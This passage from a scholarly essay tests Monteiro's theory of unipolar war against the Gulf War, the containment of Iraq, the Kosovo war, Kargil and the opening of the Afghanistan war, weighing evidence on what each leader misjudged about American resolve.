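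Glaspie left the meeting reassured because Saddam had agreed to further talks with Kuwait. She titled her cable "Saddam's Message of Friendship to President Bush" and went on leave. According to ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), a collection of diplomatic recollections, the United States protested after the invasion that Iraq had broken commitments Saddam had made to her. The cable is therefore better evidence that Washington misread Saddam than of the reverse.

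Even so, no American official had told him that the United States would fight for Kuwait. The New York Times' *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990) reproduced parts of the Iraqi government's own transcript of the meeting, whose accuracy the State Department declined to discuss. In it, Saddam said that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. A leader who believed he had permission would have had no reason to raise the subject. If the transcript is accurate on this point, he thought the Americans might object but would not accept the casualties of a large war.

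### The case that he expected American hostility

Chardell argues that Saddam invaded Kuwait because he believed the United States was already working against him. The evidence comes largely from recordings and documents that American forces captured in Iraq in 2003, which Chardell checked against Iraqi memoirs and American and British archives.

The records show that Iraq's leaders followed the end of the Cold War closely. In December 1989 Saddam recalled his ambassadors from the communist countries to discuss how Iraq would fare without two superpowers. They concluded that a Soviet leader who had given up Eastern Europe would readily abandon friends in the Middle East. In February 1990 Saddam told a summit of Arab leaders that the United States would be predominant for about five years, until Japan and a united Europe restored a balance. He expected Israel to start a war in that time, with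 American encouragement or tacit support.

A series of small events then seemed to confirm Saddam's fears. Voice of America, the US government's radio station, broadcast an editorial in Arabic that listed Iraq among the countries where secret police still ruled. The State Department published a harsh report on human rights in Iraq. Washington held back $500 million in credit for farm exports while investigators looked into fraudulent loans by an Italian bank, and Iraqi officials took the delay for a political decision. Soviet Jews were emigrating to Israel in large numbers, partly because the United States had limited how many it would accept. By the summer Saddam had concluded that Kuwait was pumping too much oil on American instructions, to weaken Iraq before an Israeli attack.

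Washington had no such plan. The Bush administration had inherited a policy of winning Iraq over, and an early paper suggested that the war with Iran might have made Iraq "a more responsible, status-quo state". Iraq's leaders did not always assume that the United States was hostile. In September 1989 one of Saddam's half-brothers warned him that the Americans wanted to control the region and saw Iraq as the only obstacle. Another half-brother, who ran Iraqi intelligence, replied that the United States had no interest in making an enemy of Iraq as long as Iraq left its vital interests alone.

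Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Several of the clearest statements that Iraq invaded Kuwait in response to a plot were made after the invasion, when Iraq's leaders needed a justification, and the memoirs were written later still. But Saddam said similar things in private before August 1990, and other governments believed he meant them. Israeli military intelligence told the British ambassador that Saddam really believed in an American and Israeli plot.

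Fear of a single superpower was only part of this outlook. The end of the Cold War made Saddam's suspicions more urgent, but they predated it. He had blamed Israel and its supporters for Arab weakness since the 1970s, and his views hardened after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Washington secretly sold arms to Iran in the mid-1980s.

### The case that Iraq could not live with the existing order

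Iraq was close to bankruptcy when its eight-year war with Iran ended in 1988. By Chardell's figures, it owed about $26 billion abroad, plus $40–50 billion to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Its oil revenue in 1989 was $13.3 billion, half its prewar level.

In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait to cancel a debt of $8 billion and grant it another $10 billion, and Kuwait refused. Kuwait was producing up to 2 million barrels of oil a day against a quota of 1.5 million, which held down oil prices. Iraq also accused Kuwait of taking $2.4 billion worth of oil from a field on their border. American officials calculated that even a higher oil price and a larger quota would raise Iraq's revenue by only about $1 billion by 1992.

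These figures explain why Saddam put a low value on peace, and why Kuwait was the target even though most of his threats that spring were against Israel. They do not by themselves explain the invasion, because a government short of money could have taken a smaller piece of territory and bargained, or kept up its threats until its neighbours paid. Chardell goes further and argues that Kuwait's oil was not an end in itself. That probably understates the economic motive, since a government that believes its neighbour is waging economic war on it can see its debts as part of the threat.

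The debts are also awkward for a theory based on the number of great powers, because they came from a war that Iraq started in 1980, when there were two superpowers. Iraq was revisionist long before the world became unipolar. Its governments had claimed some or all of Kuwait several times since the 1930s.

### Which explanation fits Monteiro's second route

The Iraqi government at first considered the kind of small, testing change that begins Monteiro's second route. According to Chardell, its first plan was to seize two Kuwaiti islands at the head of the Gulf and push no more than 30 to 50 kilometres across the border, and its second was to take the whole country. Saddam preferred the smaller plan until late July, when he concluded that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

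That change of plan is hard to reconcile with the belief that Washington would not object, because Saddam would then have had no need for leverage against an American attack. But he was worried about his own survival, so invading would have made little sense if he had been sure that the Americans would go to war to expel him. He most likely expected American hostility whatever he did and thought he could limit it. Even so, he misjudged how far the United States would go to reverse the invasion.

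The Gulf War therefore took the form of the second route, testing, but Saddam's motive came partly from the fear that drives the first. This helps Monteiro's argument in one respect, because the testing route does not easily explain why a weak state wants to change the status quo at all, and Chardell's records show a motive that came partly from unipolarity. The records also contradict the simpler claim in the 2011 article that Saddam was convinced the United States would not intervene.

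### Why Iraq did not leave

Saddam had more than five months to withdraw before the bombing started. He may have thought until late in the crisis that the Americans were bluffing, or that his army could hurt them enough to make them stop. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that even some Iraqis thought he had made a string of errors, including underestimating the coalition's resolve and overestimating his own forces.

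Saddam also had reason to doubt that withdrawal would make him safe. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, American aims changed in October 1990, when the administration concluded that it had to contain his power to threaten his neighbours as well as expel Iraq from Kuwait. A prompt retreat would have saved the army that Washington now wanted to weaken. The American threat to attack if Iraq stayed in Kuwait was credible, but the United States could not easily promise to leave Iraq alone after a withdrawal.

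Iraq's behaviour during the war suggests that Saddam thought he had some influence over American hostility. He fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but did not use his chemical weapons. In Middle East Quarterly's *Saad al-Bazzaz*, an Iraqi editor who had been close to the government attributes this restraint to an American warning. In Geneva on 9 January, the secretary of state, James Baker, had told Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that Iraq would be punished if it used chemical weapons. If Saddam had been certain that the Americans meant to destroy him whatever he did, the warning would have given him little reason to hold back.

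Bombing also changed Saddam Hussein's position on Kuwait. In mid-February his government spoke publicly of withdrawal for the first time and began to bargain through Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Iraqis asked for three months to leave, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, talked them down to six weeks. Bush demanded that they start by noon on 23 February, New York time, and finish within a week. Iraq probably could not have removed most of its heavy equipment that quickly.

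Gorbachev spent 23 February telephoning other leaders to persuade them that Iraq would leave. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev (1991) wrote in his diary that the leaders were humouring Gorbachev and that Bush did not want Saddam to withdraw. Chernyaev was angry on Gorbachev's behalf and was guessing at American motives. But his guess fits the objective that Bush and Scowcroft later described, since a negotiated retreat would have freed Kuwait without doing much more to reduce the threat from Iraq. By February, a bargain that restored the border might no longer have satisfied Washington. In August it probably would have, so Saddam's refusal to leave then owes more to his misjudgment and to what he hoped to gain than to American aims.

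### Whether a Soviet patron would have prevented the war

Soon after the defeat, Aziz complained to reporters that Iraq no longer had a patron. With Soviet backing, he said, "none of this would have happened". Monteiro cites the remark, from a *New York Times* report of 2 March 1991, as evidence that unipolarity made the war possible.

Aziz could have meant that Moscow would have stopped Iraq from invading, or that it would have stopped the United States from responding. Only the second meaning directly supports Monteiro's argument. As the foreign minister of a defeated government, Aziz also had an interest in blaming an absent ally for a decision made in Baghdad.

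Soviet conduct during the crisis bears out his point about the loss of support. In the National Security Archive's *From a conversation with the Deputy Prime Minister* (1990), a Soviet record of Gorbachev's meeting with Aziz on 5 September, Gorbachev asked, as a mediator would, whether Iraq had anything new to offer toward a political settlement. Chernyaev recorded that the following February Gorbachev was still telling an Arab visitor that Soviet unity with the United States against aggression was inviolable. History News Network's *Hussein Wanted Soviets to Head Off U.S. in 1991* reports that when the ground war began, Saddam called Gorbachev a "scoundrel" in front of his aides.

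A more hostile Soviet government could have made the war much harder by vetoing the resolution that authorised force, continuing to arm Iraq, and tying down American troops in Europe. In late 1990 the United States moved an armoured corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia, and that corps made the main attack on Iraq's best divisions. No American president would have moved those forces out of Germany at the height of the Cold War. This is stronger evidence for Monteiro's argument than the remark, because it shows how the absence of a rival made it easier for the United States to fight.

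Moscow would not necessarily have protected an Iraqi conquest, even if it had remained a committed patron. It suspended arms deliveries to Iraq, its own client, when Iraq attacked Iran in 1980. A patron with something to lose might have restrained Saddam before he invaded Kuwait. The records that Chardell examined also rule out the popular claim that Saddam invaded because he expected the Soviets to rescue him. His government had stopped counting on Soviet help months earlier. Losing his patron made Saddam more afraid and made it easier for the United States to respond.

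### Keeping the restored order

In April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept its border with Kuwait and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with any missile that could fly farther than 150 kilometres. International inspectors would supervise the disarmament. Sanctions would stay until Iraq complied.

The inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, most of which had survived the bombing. But Iraq hid documents and obstructed visits, and the two sides never agreed on whether it had complied. In March 1992 Aziz went to the Security Council to argue that Iraq had complied. MEES's *The Political Scene* (1992) reported that he failed to persuade the Council and that there was no sign of a major split among its permanent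 members over sanctions. He was making the same case two years later, when the American writer Daniel Pipes interviewed him in New York for *The View from Baghdad*.

The United States, Britain and France closed much of Iraq's airspace to Iraqi aircraft. They set up a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel in April 1991 to protect the Kurds. In August 1992 they added another south of the 32nd parallel, where the Iraqi army was still attacking Shia rebels. No Security Council resolution explicitly authorised either zone. By 2003 allied aircraft had flown well over 150,000 sorties in the south, and they flew about 36,000 in the north between 1997 and 2003. In June 1996 a truck bomb in Saudi Arabia killed 19 American airmen at a complex that housed crews who patrolled the southern zone.

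Iraq tested these arrangements repeatedly, and the United States answered with troop deployments or air strikes.

| Date | What Iraq did | How the United States responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | Moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, bringing its forces near the border to more than 60,000 | Ordered tens of thousands of troops to the Gulf; Iraq pulled back before most of them arrived |
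| August–September 1996 | Sent troops into Erbil, in the Kurdish north, at the invitation of one Kurdish faction | Fired 44 cruise missiles at air defences in the south and extended the southern no-fly zone to the 33rd parallel |
| December 1998 | Obstructed weapons inspectors | Bombed Iraq for four days with Britain, using about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties |

After 1990, the crisis of 1994 is the closest match to Monteiro's second route. Iraq made a limited move near the same border, the United States made its limit clear within days, and Iraq withdrew its forces. A month later it formally recognised Kuwait. This time Saddam knew that Washington would fight, and it was already sending troops. Removing uncertainty about what the United States would tolerate may have helped prevent a second war, if that uncertainty had helped cause the first.

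The strikes of 1996 and 1998 had less to do with Kuwait. In 1996 the Iraqi army moved within Iraq's own borders, and the United States responded by striking targets hundreds of kilometres away. In 1998 the dispute was over Iraq's weapons. Washington kept all its demands after both strikes, and Saddam remained in power. The inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years, so the attack on Iraq's suspected weapons sites also ended the best means of learning what they contained. Iraq then began firing on aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones, and American and British pilots fired more than 1,000 missiles and bombs in the first eight months of 1999.

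### Whether containment still preserved the status quo

Containment protected the border between Iraq and Kuwait but did less to preserve the government's rule inside Iraq. Baghdad withdrew its administration from much of the Kurdish north in late 1991, and the Kurds elected their own parliament the next year under the protection of allied aircraft. Iraq's international borders did not change, but its government no longer controlled all the territory within them.

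Alignments changed too. In their 1998 essay, Bush and Scowcroft wrote that American forces had come to help their Arab allies and "left again when the job was done". Most left in 1991, but thousands stayed to enforce the no-fly zones. The United States also signed a defence agreement with Kuwait, which it had had no treaty to defend a year earlier. By the mid-1990s its permanent military presence in the Gulf was much larger than the one that had made Saddam suspicious in 1990.

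The distribution of power changed most. Iraq's army had shrunk from about a million soldiers to about 400,000, and the sanctions kept it from buying modern weapons. If the status quo is the situation in July 1990, the United States had shifted the regional balance sharply against Iraq and was keeping it there. But if the status quo dates from the ceasefire of April 1991, the United States was defending an order that the Security Council had approved and that Iraq had accepted under duress. Both baselines are defensible, though the earlier one seems too strict, because it makes a superpower offensive if it disarms a defeated aggressor. With the later one, a superpower can revise the status quo in a single war and call everything it does afterwards defensive.

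The ceasefire resolution promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. Yet in May 1991 Bush said that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that disarmament alone should end them. Saddam could reasonably conclude that if he fully complied, he would lose his weapons and remain under sanctions. The argument of *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* implies that a government in that position is likely to obstruct inspectors, even if it has little left to hide.

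In October 1998 President Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam's government. By Monteiro's definitions, a superpower that seeks to replace a hostile government with a friendly one is trying to change an alignment in its own favour, so the stated American aim was offensive from that point. Until the invasion of March 2003, the United States used only air patrols, sanctions and money for exiles. Monteiro dates the American turn to offensive dominance in the Middle East to late 2001, but Washington had adopted that aim in Iraq three years earlier and was only unwilling to commit the forces needed to achieve it.

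## Kosovo in 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority, and Serbia was part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. Monteiro counts the war as another case, after Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, in which a weak state misjudged what the United States would tolerate. It is a harder case for his theory than the Gulf War, because Serbia had not crossed a border and had the support of Russia, a nuclear power.

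### From the end of autonomy to the bombing

Kosovo had broad autonomy under Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution. Milosevic rose to power in the late 1980s by championing the province's Serb minority, and he abolished Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. By 1998 Serbian police and Yugoslav troops were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force that wanted independence. According to Brookings (2001), the KLA set out to provoke harsh repression and succeeded. The number of refugees grew from 42,000 in June 1998 to more than 200,000 in October.

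In October 1998, under threat of NATO bombing, Milosevic agreed to withdraw some of his forces and to admit 2,000 unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE). The monitors could not stop the violence. On 15 January 1999 Serb forces killed 45 Kosovo Albanians in the village of Racak. The United States, Russia and four Western European governments then summoned both sides to talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The Kosovo Albanians signed the proposed agreement on 18 March, the Serbs refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

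NATO aircraft flew about 38,000 sorties. *The Conflict over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001) reports that Yugoslav forces fired some 845 surface-to-air missiles but brought down only two crewed aircraft, whose pilots both survived. The Yugoslav commander in Kosovo said air strikes had killed 161 of his soldiers. The bombing also killed about 500 civilians.

Meanwhile Serb forces drove at least 863,000 Kosovo Albanians out of the province. Perhaps 590,000 more fled their homes but stayed in Kosovo, though no international observers were there to check the figure. The OSCE estimated that the war may have displaced more than 90 percent of the Albanian population. Between 1998 and 2000 the conflict left more than 13,000 people dead or missing, most of them Kosovo Albanians.

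Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June. A week later the Security Council put them into Resolution 1244, and the bombing stopped.

### Why Milosevic refused the Rambouillet agreement

The draft agreement would have ended Serbian control of Kosovo in practice. It would have cut the Serb presence to 2,500 border troops and 75 border police and brought in a NATO-led force, which planners expected to number about 38,000. After three years, an international meeting would settle the province's future, partly on the basis of "the will of the people". Most Kosovars were Albanians who wanted independence, so the Serbs expected to lose Kosovo.

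Another clause would have given NATO troops free passage through the whole of Yugoslavia. It later became notorious, but it probably did not cause the refusal. The Serb delegates did not give it as a reason at the time, and they declined to discuss the military terms. Western officials told Hosmer that they would have limited the clause to Kosovo if the Serbs had asked.

Hosmer argues that Milosevic judged every option by how it would affect his hold on power. He had built his career on Serb control of Kosovo, which many Serbs regard as the birthplace of their culture. In opinion surveys, the share of Serbians opposed to NATO troops in Kosovo rose from 78 to 91 percent between the Rambouillet talks and a follow-up meeting in Paris in March. His Socialist Party also won more than 20 seats in the Serbian parliament from Kosovo, because Albanians boycotted the elections and his supporters stuffed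 the ballot boxes. Some of his advisers told him that air strikes would strengthen him politically, but that foreign troops in Kosovo could bring him down.

These motives fit poorly with a theory in which states seek to survive. Serbia could have survived losing Kosovo, but Milosevic was less sure that he would. He chose a war that was bad for the country because he thought peace on NATO's terms would be worse for him.

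Milosevic had reason to doubt that one more concession would be the last. In October 1998 he had accepted a partial withdrawal and unarmed monitors. Four months later the Western governments wanted a nearly complete withdrawal and a NATO army. At Rambouillet, American officials also showed the Kosovo Albanians a draft letter from Secretary of State Madeleine Albright confirming their right to hold a referendum after three years. The demands had grown partly because violence continued after the October agreement, so Milosevic bore much of the responsibility. But the new demands gave him little reason to trust an assurance that Kosovo would stay in Serbia.

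### What he misjudged

Monteiro's claim that Serbian leaders miscalculated American tolerance of ethnic violence in Kosovo fits 1998 better than 1999. NATO had not acted on its earlier warnings, and during the October 1998 negotiations Milosevic asked the American envoy, Richard Holbrooke, whether the Americans were crazy enough to bomb over Kosovo. By March 1999 he knew they would. Holbrooke gave him a last warning on 21 March and asked whether he understood what would happen next. According to Holbrooke, Milosevic answered, "Yes. You'll bomb us." His army had already left its barracks and dispersed its fuel.

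In Kosovo, the United States said what it would not tolerate and how it would punish a violation, which it had not done before Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait. War followed anyway, so clearer signals cannot prevent every war that starts when a state tests a superpower's limits.

Milosevic underestimated how long the bombing would last. Reports were circulating in NATO capitals and Belgrade that the first strikes would take only two or three days. The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 had lasted four days and left Saddam in power and defiant, and Hosmer suggests that Milosevic expected something similar. If so, a limited strike meant to enforce the order in the Gulf made Milosevic less afraid of the next American threat.

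### The attempt to divide NATO

Milosevic thought that a longer bombing campaign would let him break up the coalition behind it. Posen (2000), in *The War for Kosovo*, argues that this was the core of a deliberate strategy. Serbia could not defeat NATO, but it could keep fighting as long as there was a chance of splitting the alliance. Hosmer largely agrees and describes how Milosevic hoped to do this.

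The mass expulsion of Albanians was one way for Milosevic to put pressure on NATO. Hosmer infers that it had several aims, including destroying the KLA's base of support and permanently changing Kosovo's population. It would also burden NATO governments with a refugee crisis, threaten the stability of Albania and Macedonia, and make the bombing look counterproductive. Milosevic also expected civilian deaths in Serbia to turn Western voters against the war. His military chiefs reportedly promised to shoot down 10 to 20 aircraft, which would have given him captured pilots to bargain with.

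The expulsions had the opposite effect. Television pictures of refugees, some of them packed into trains, persuaded doubtful Europeans that the bombing was justified. The expulsions also hardened NATO's terms, since the refugees would not go home while Serb forces remained. One Western official thought that without the expulsions, the alliance might not have kept up the bombing for more than a couple of weeks. After the war, a senior Serb official admitted that Belgrade had never expected NATO to stay united through ten weeks of bombing.

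Milosevic was wrong about the outcome, but the coalition had weak points. Greece and Italy both urged a pause in the bombing. In May the German Green Party, whose support kept the government in office, voted 444 to 318 to call for a limited halt rather than an immediate and unconditional one. An American president who needs allies for bases and legitimacy also has to keep the support of their voters, so a weak opponent can try to turn those voters against the war as well as fight the American army. Monteiro's theory concentrates on whether the weak state has a great-power ally and covers much less of what that state can do to the superpower's allies.

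### Why he settled

On 2 June the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, and the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Ahtisaari said that the terms were not negotiable and that any later offer would be worse. Milosevic asked each man whether accepting would stop the bombing. Both said yes, and he agreed the next day.

Hosmer concludes that Milosevic gave in mainly because he feared much heavier bombing. By then NATO had hit bridges, factories and the electricity supply, and Serb leaders believed it would destroy the rest if they refused. A long power cut would have left three-quarters of Serbian homes without heating in winter. Public support for resisting NATO had also fallen. Crowds of up to 100,000 attended anti-NATO concerts in Belgrade in early April, but by late May only a few dozen people came. Concessions that might have forced Milosevic from office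 in March had become safer for him than continuing the war.

By contrast, Hosmer finds that damage to the army had little influence. Most of its tanks and artillery survived, and Serb units went on expelling civilians until the end. He also treats the possibility of a ground invasion as a lesser factor, since NATO would have needed two or three months to assemble the troops.

The US Air Force sponsored Hosmer's study, which credits air power with the decisive role. Hosmer acknowledges that, without Serbian documents, any account of Milosevic's reasons is somewhat speculative. Much of the testimony comes from Serb officials who had lost a war and wanted to show that they had had no choice. The heavier bombing, the talk of invasion and Russia's change of position also came within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But Hosmer's evidence also includes the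 polls, the shrinking crowds and protests in towns that had supported Milosevic, which all point to bombing as a major cause.

Posen offers a different but compatible explanation for the timing. He argues that Milosevic settled once it was clear that the coalition would not split, and that he obtained better terms than those he had refused at Rambouillet. Posen judges that the Serbian strategy "on the whole worked surprisingly well". Monteiro, who cites both Posen and Daniel Lake's *The Limits of Coercive Air Power* (2009), calls the June offer a compromise. Hosmer thinks the terms gave Milosevic only some political cover.

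| Issue | Rambouillet draft | June 1999 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Serb forces in Kosovo | Cut to 2,500 border troops and 75 police over 6 to 12 months | All out within 11 days, with hundreds allowed back later for limited tasks |
| NATO access | All of Yugoslavia | Kosovo only |
| Kosovo's future | A final settlement after three years, based partly on "the will of the people" | Self-government, with regard for Yugoslav sovereignty and no mention of a popular vote |
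| Civilian administration | Run by the OSCE with the European Union | Run by the United Nations |

On paper, Milosevic gained something on every issue except the withdrawal of his forces, which mattered most to control of the province. Once they had gone, he could not protect the Serbs in Kosovo, and most of them were already starting to leave. The wording on Kosovo's future was also weaker than he claimed, because under Resolution 1244 negotiators were to take "full account" of the Rambouillet agreement as well as of Yugoslav sovereignty. Posen wrote within a year of the war, when Kosovo's status was still open. Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2008 makes Hosmer's harsher assessment more convincing.

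Hosmer adds that Milosevic could almost certainly have gotten a better agreement before 1999. NATO had hoped to win with a few days of bombing.

### Russia as a protector

Monteiro argues that a major power such as Russia is a poor substitute for a great-power protector, and Russia's conduct in 1999 mostly supports him. The lower house of Russia's parliament voted 279 to 30 to send Yugoslavia military aid and advisers, and Milosevic proposed that Yugoslavia join a union with Russia and Belarus. But President Boris Yeltsin refused to send weapons. He suspended formal relations with NATO, and his only military move was to station an intelligence ship near the Adriatic.

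Russia had little ability to do more. Countries that supported NATO controlled the land and air routes to Serbia, and a blockade could have closed Montenegro's ports. Russia also needed Western help to avoid defaulting on its loans from the International Monetary Fund and to reschedule about $31 billion of private debt. Its nuclear weapons protected Russia from attack, but they could protect Serbia only if Yeltsin was willing to risk war with NATO, and he was not.

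In the end Russia put pressure on Serbia rather than on NATO. By late May Russian officials believed that a ground invasion was coming, which would have forced Yeltsin either to help the Serbs or to be seen abandoning them. The Americans encouraged that belief. On the morning of 2 June, Russia finally accepted that all Serb forces must leave Kosovo, and Chernomyrdin flew to Belgrade with Ahtisaari. Milosevic later said that if he had rejected a plan endorsed by Russia, NATO could have called the Serbs unreasonable and bombed them harder. Russia's endorsement thus made the threat of heavier bombing more believable.

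Milosevic had started the war expecting Russian support. Oleg Levitin, who worked on Balkan policy in the Russian foreign ministry at the time, wrote that Moscow's stubborn backing of the Serb negotiators "gave a false signal to Belgrade" and made the government there less flexible. Russia's backing encouraged Serbia to resist but did not make attacking more dangerous for NATO.

Kosovo complicates the idea that weak states resist because they have no protector. Saddam knew in 1990 that he had lost Soviet protection, whereas Milosevic in 1999 believed he still had Russia's, yet both defied the United States. The lack of a protector explains why the Americans could attack each of them at little risk, but it explains less well why either leader resisted.

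Yugoslavia had no patron after it broke with Moscow in 1948, and it belonged to neither bloc. During the Cold War it still benefited from the caution each superpower showed when the other might respond, and it lost that protection when the Cold War ended. NATO would hardly have bombed a country in south-eastern Europe for 78 days while Soviet armies stood in Hungary and East Germany. This supports Monteiro's claim that the number of great powers affects how much states stand to lose in a war, even states that never had a guarantee.

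Russia got Serbia a few concessions, including UN control of the civilian administration. Milosevic wanted the UN in charge partly because Russia and China had vetoes on the Security Council. In his victory speech on 10 June, he said that by insisting on a UN role Yugoslavia had helped "to prevent the creation of a unipolar world". But NATO had started the war without the Council's approval, and NATO commanders would lead the troops in Kosovo.

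### Whether NATO defended the status quo

Monteiro called the Kosovo war defensive in 2011, but according to Taliaferro, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro's later book pairs it with the 2003 Iraq War as an offensive case. The summary of the chapter on these wars, *Conflict in the Post–Cold War Era* (Monteiro, 2014), attributes the wars in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq to American preponderance under "defensive or offensive dominance", without specifying which applies to Kosovo.

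One reason to call the war defensive is that the United States and most of its NATO allies opposed independence for Kosovo. *Pivotal deterrence and the Kosovo war* describes the goal of Western policy before the war as getting "Serbia out of Kosovo, not Kosovo out of Serbia". The Rambouillet draft and Resolution 1244 both affirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Western governments also feared that the fighting would spread to Albania and to Macedonia, which had its own ethnic divisions, and a wider war could have changed several borders. NATO was trying to restore the status quo if that includes the autonomy Kosovo had before 1989.

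The first argument for calling the war offensive is that NATO attacked a recognised state over its treatment of people within its own borders, and replaced that state's army in one of its provinces with a force under NATO command. Taliaferro grouped the war with NATO's eastward expansion, as part of an American effort to secure a dominant military role in Europe. Albright's draft letter shows that the United States was prepared to open a path to independence so that the Kosovo Albanians would sign. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States recognised it the next day.

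Monteiro classifies a strategy by its aim, and Kosovo's independence is weaker evidence of American aims in 1999 than it seems. Kosovo declared independence nine years after the war, when much had changed, including the government in Belgrade, where Milosevic had lost power in October 2000. The draft letter is better evidence because it was written before the bombing. It shows that American officials knew their terms could lead to a new border and thought the risk acceptable.

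Monteiro's definition of the status quo makes the case harder to settle, because a government's violence against its own citizens does not directly change any of its three parts. Serbia had not annexed territory, switched sides or built a new weapon. NATO was enforcing a limit on how a government could treat its people, and that limit was not clearly part of the existing order in 1999. A superpower that adds such a rule and enforces it by war is changing the order in at least one respect, even if its reasons are humane and all borders stay the same.

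The war therefore fits the defensive label only loosely, because it aimed to preserve Yugoslavia's formal borders but change who governed inside them. Monteiro classifies the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001 as offensive, so if Kosovo belongs with them, the Gulf War is the only one of the four that clearly began with a superpower defending the status quo. The general claim that a dominant superpower fights weak states would still hold, but there would be much less evidence that it does so even when it only wants to preserve the status quo.

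### The Kargil War

Monteiro also expects a superpower's war to make wars elsewhere more likely, because the superpower is less able to manage other disputes. His example is the Kargil War between India and Pakistan. In May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed into the Kargil sector of Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought there until early July. On 4 July, after the bombing of Yugoslavia had ended, President Bill Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and its forces had left by 26 July.

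Monteiro offers little evidence beyond their timing to connect the two wars. In a footnote he concedes that Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years earlier. He adds that, "coincidentally or not", Pakistan put the plan into motion only after the Kosovo war began. To show that the timing was more than a coincidence, he would need evidence that Pakistan's leaders thought about Kosovo when they chose the date.

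A simpler explanation for the timing is that Indian troops left many of their highest mountain posts each winter, and Pakistan had to occupy the heights before they returned in the spring. The nuclear tests that both countries carried out in May 1998 are another possible cause. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro noted that some scholars see Kargil as evidence of a "stability-instability paradox", in which nuclear weapons make a full-scale war so dangerous that governments feel safer starting a small one.

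It is also unclear what the United States could have done differently if it had been at peace. The Pakistani operation was secret, so Washington had no obvious opportunity to prevent it. Once the fighting began, American influence came from diplomatic pressure on Pakistan, which did not require the aircraft over Serbia. Clinton may have had more time for the crisis after the bombing ended, but Indian counterattacks had also weakened Pakistan's position by July.

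Monteiro expects war between major powers such as India and Pakistan to be unlikely while the superpower defends the status quo. American distraction in Kosovo would explain why the two countries fought at Kargil anyway. Without that explanation, Kargil is an exception to his theory. The war began a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, which he expects to make a state secure.

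## Afghanistan in 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, killing nearly 3,000 people. The group's leader, Osama bin Laden, lived in Afghanistan as a guest of the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, and within two months the Taliban had lost power.

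This war is even harder to classify than the one in Kosovo. In 1991 the United States could restore Kuwait's border and stop, but in 2001 it had no earlier arrangement to restore, because al-Qaeda had taken no territory and the Taliban had governed from Kabul for five years. To prevent another attack, it had to change conditions inside Afghanistan, and it ended up replacing the Taliban government.

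### The demands

By 2001, the dispute over bin Laden was three years old. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan that month and later indicted bin Laden.

In Resolution 1267, the United Nations (1999) demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden for trial and stop letting terrorists use their territory. The Taliban did not comply, and the UN Security Council (2000) repeated the demands in Resolution 1333 and added an arms embargo. The United States and Russia sponsored the second resolution together, and it passed 13–0, with China and Malaysia abstaining (Arms Control Association, 2001).

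After the September attacks, the Security Council said the Taliban must carry out the existing resolutions "immediately and unconditionally", according to UN News' *Security Council urges Taliban to comply with texts ordering bin Laden handover*, but it made no new demands. President George W. Bush asked for much more in a speech to Congress on 20 September.

| Date | Who made the demand | What the Taliban had to do | Penalty for refusing |
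|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Security Council | Hand over bin Laden; stop sheltering and training terrorists | Flight ban and frozen assets |
| December 2000 | Security Council | The same, and close the training camps | Arms embargo, tighter flight ban and closure of Taliban offices abroad |
| September 2001 | Bush | Hand over all al-Qaeda's leaders and every other terrorist; close the camps for good and let Americans inspect them; free detained foreigners | War |

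Bush said the Taliban would hand over the terrorists or share their fate. This implied that they could stay in power if they complied, but they had little reason to rely on it. Because the demand covered every terrorist in the country, the United States could always have said that the Taliban had not met it. American officials had also begun to consider removing the Taliban before the attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, senior officials agreed on 10 September to give the Taliban a last warning, then support their Afghan opponents, and try to topple their leaders by covert action if nothing else worked.

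### Why the Taliban refused

The Taliban's leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar, had the final say on whether to give up bin Laden, and his followers disagreed about what he should do. On 20 September a large council of clerics in Kabul recommended that he encourage bin Laden to leave the country voluntarily, at a time of bin Laden's choosing. The clerics also called for holy war if the United States invaded. Omar did not send bin Laden away. Robert Grenier, the CIA's station chief in Pakistan, wrote in his memoir that he met one of Omar's senior commanders twice that autumn and suggested that the commander seize power and hand bin Laden over, but the commander did not act.

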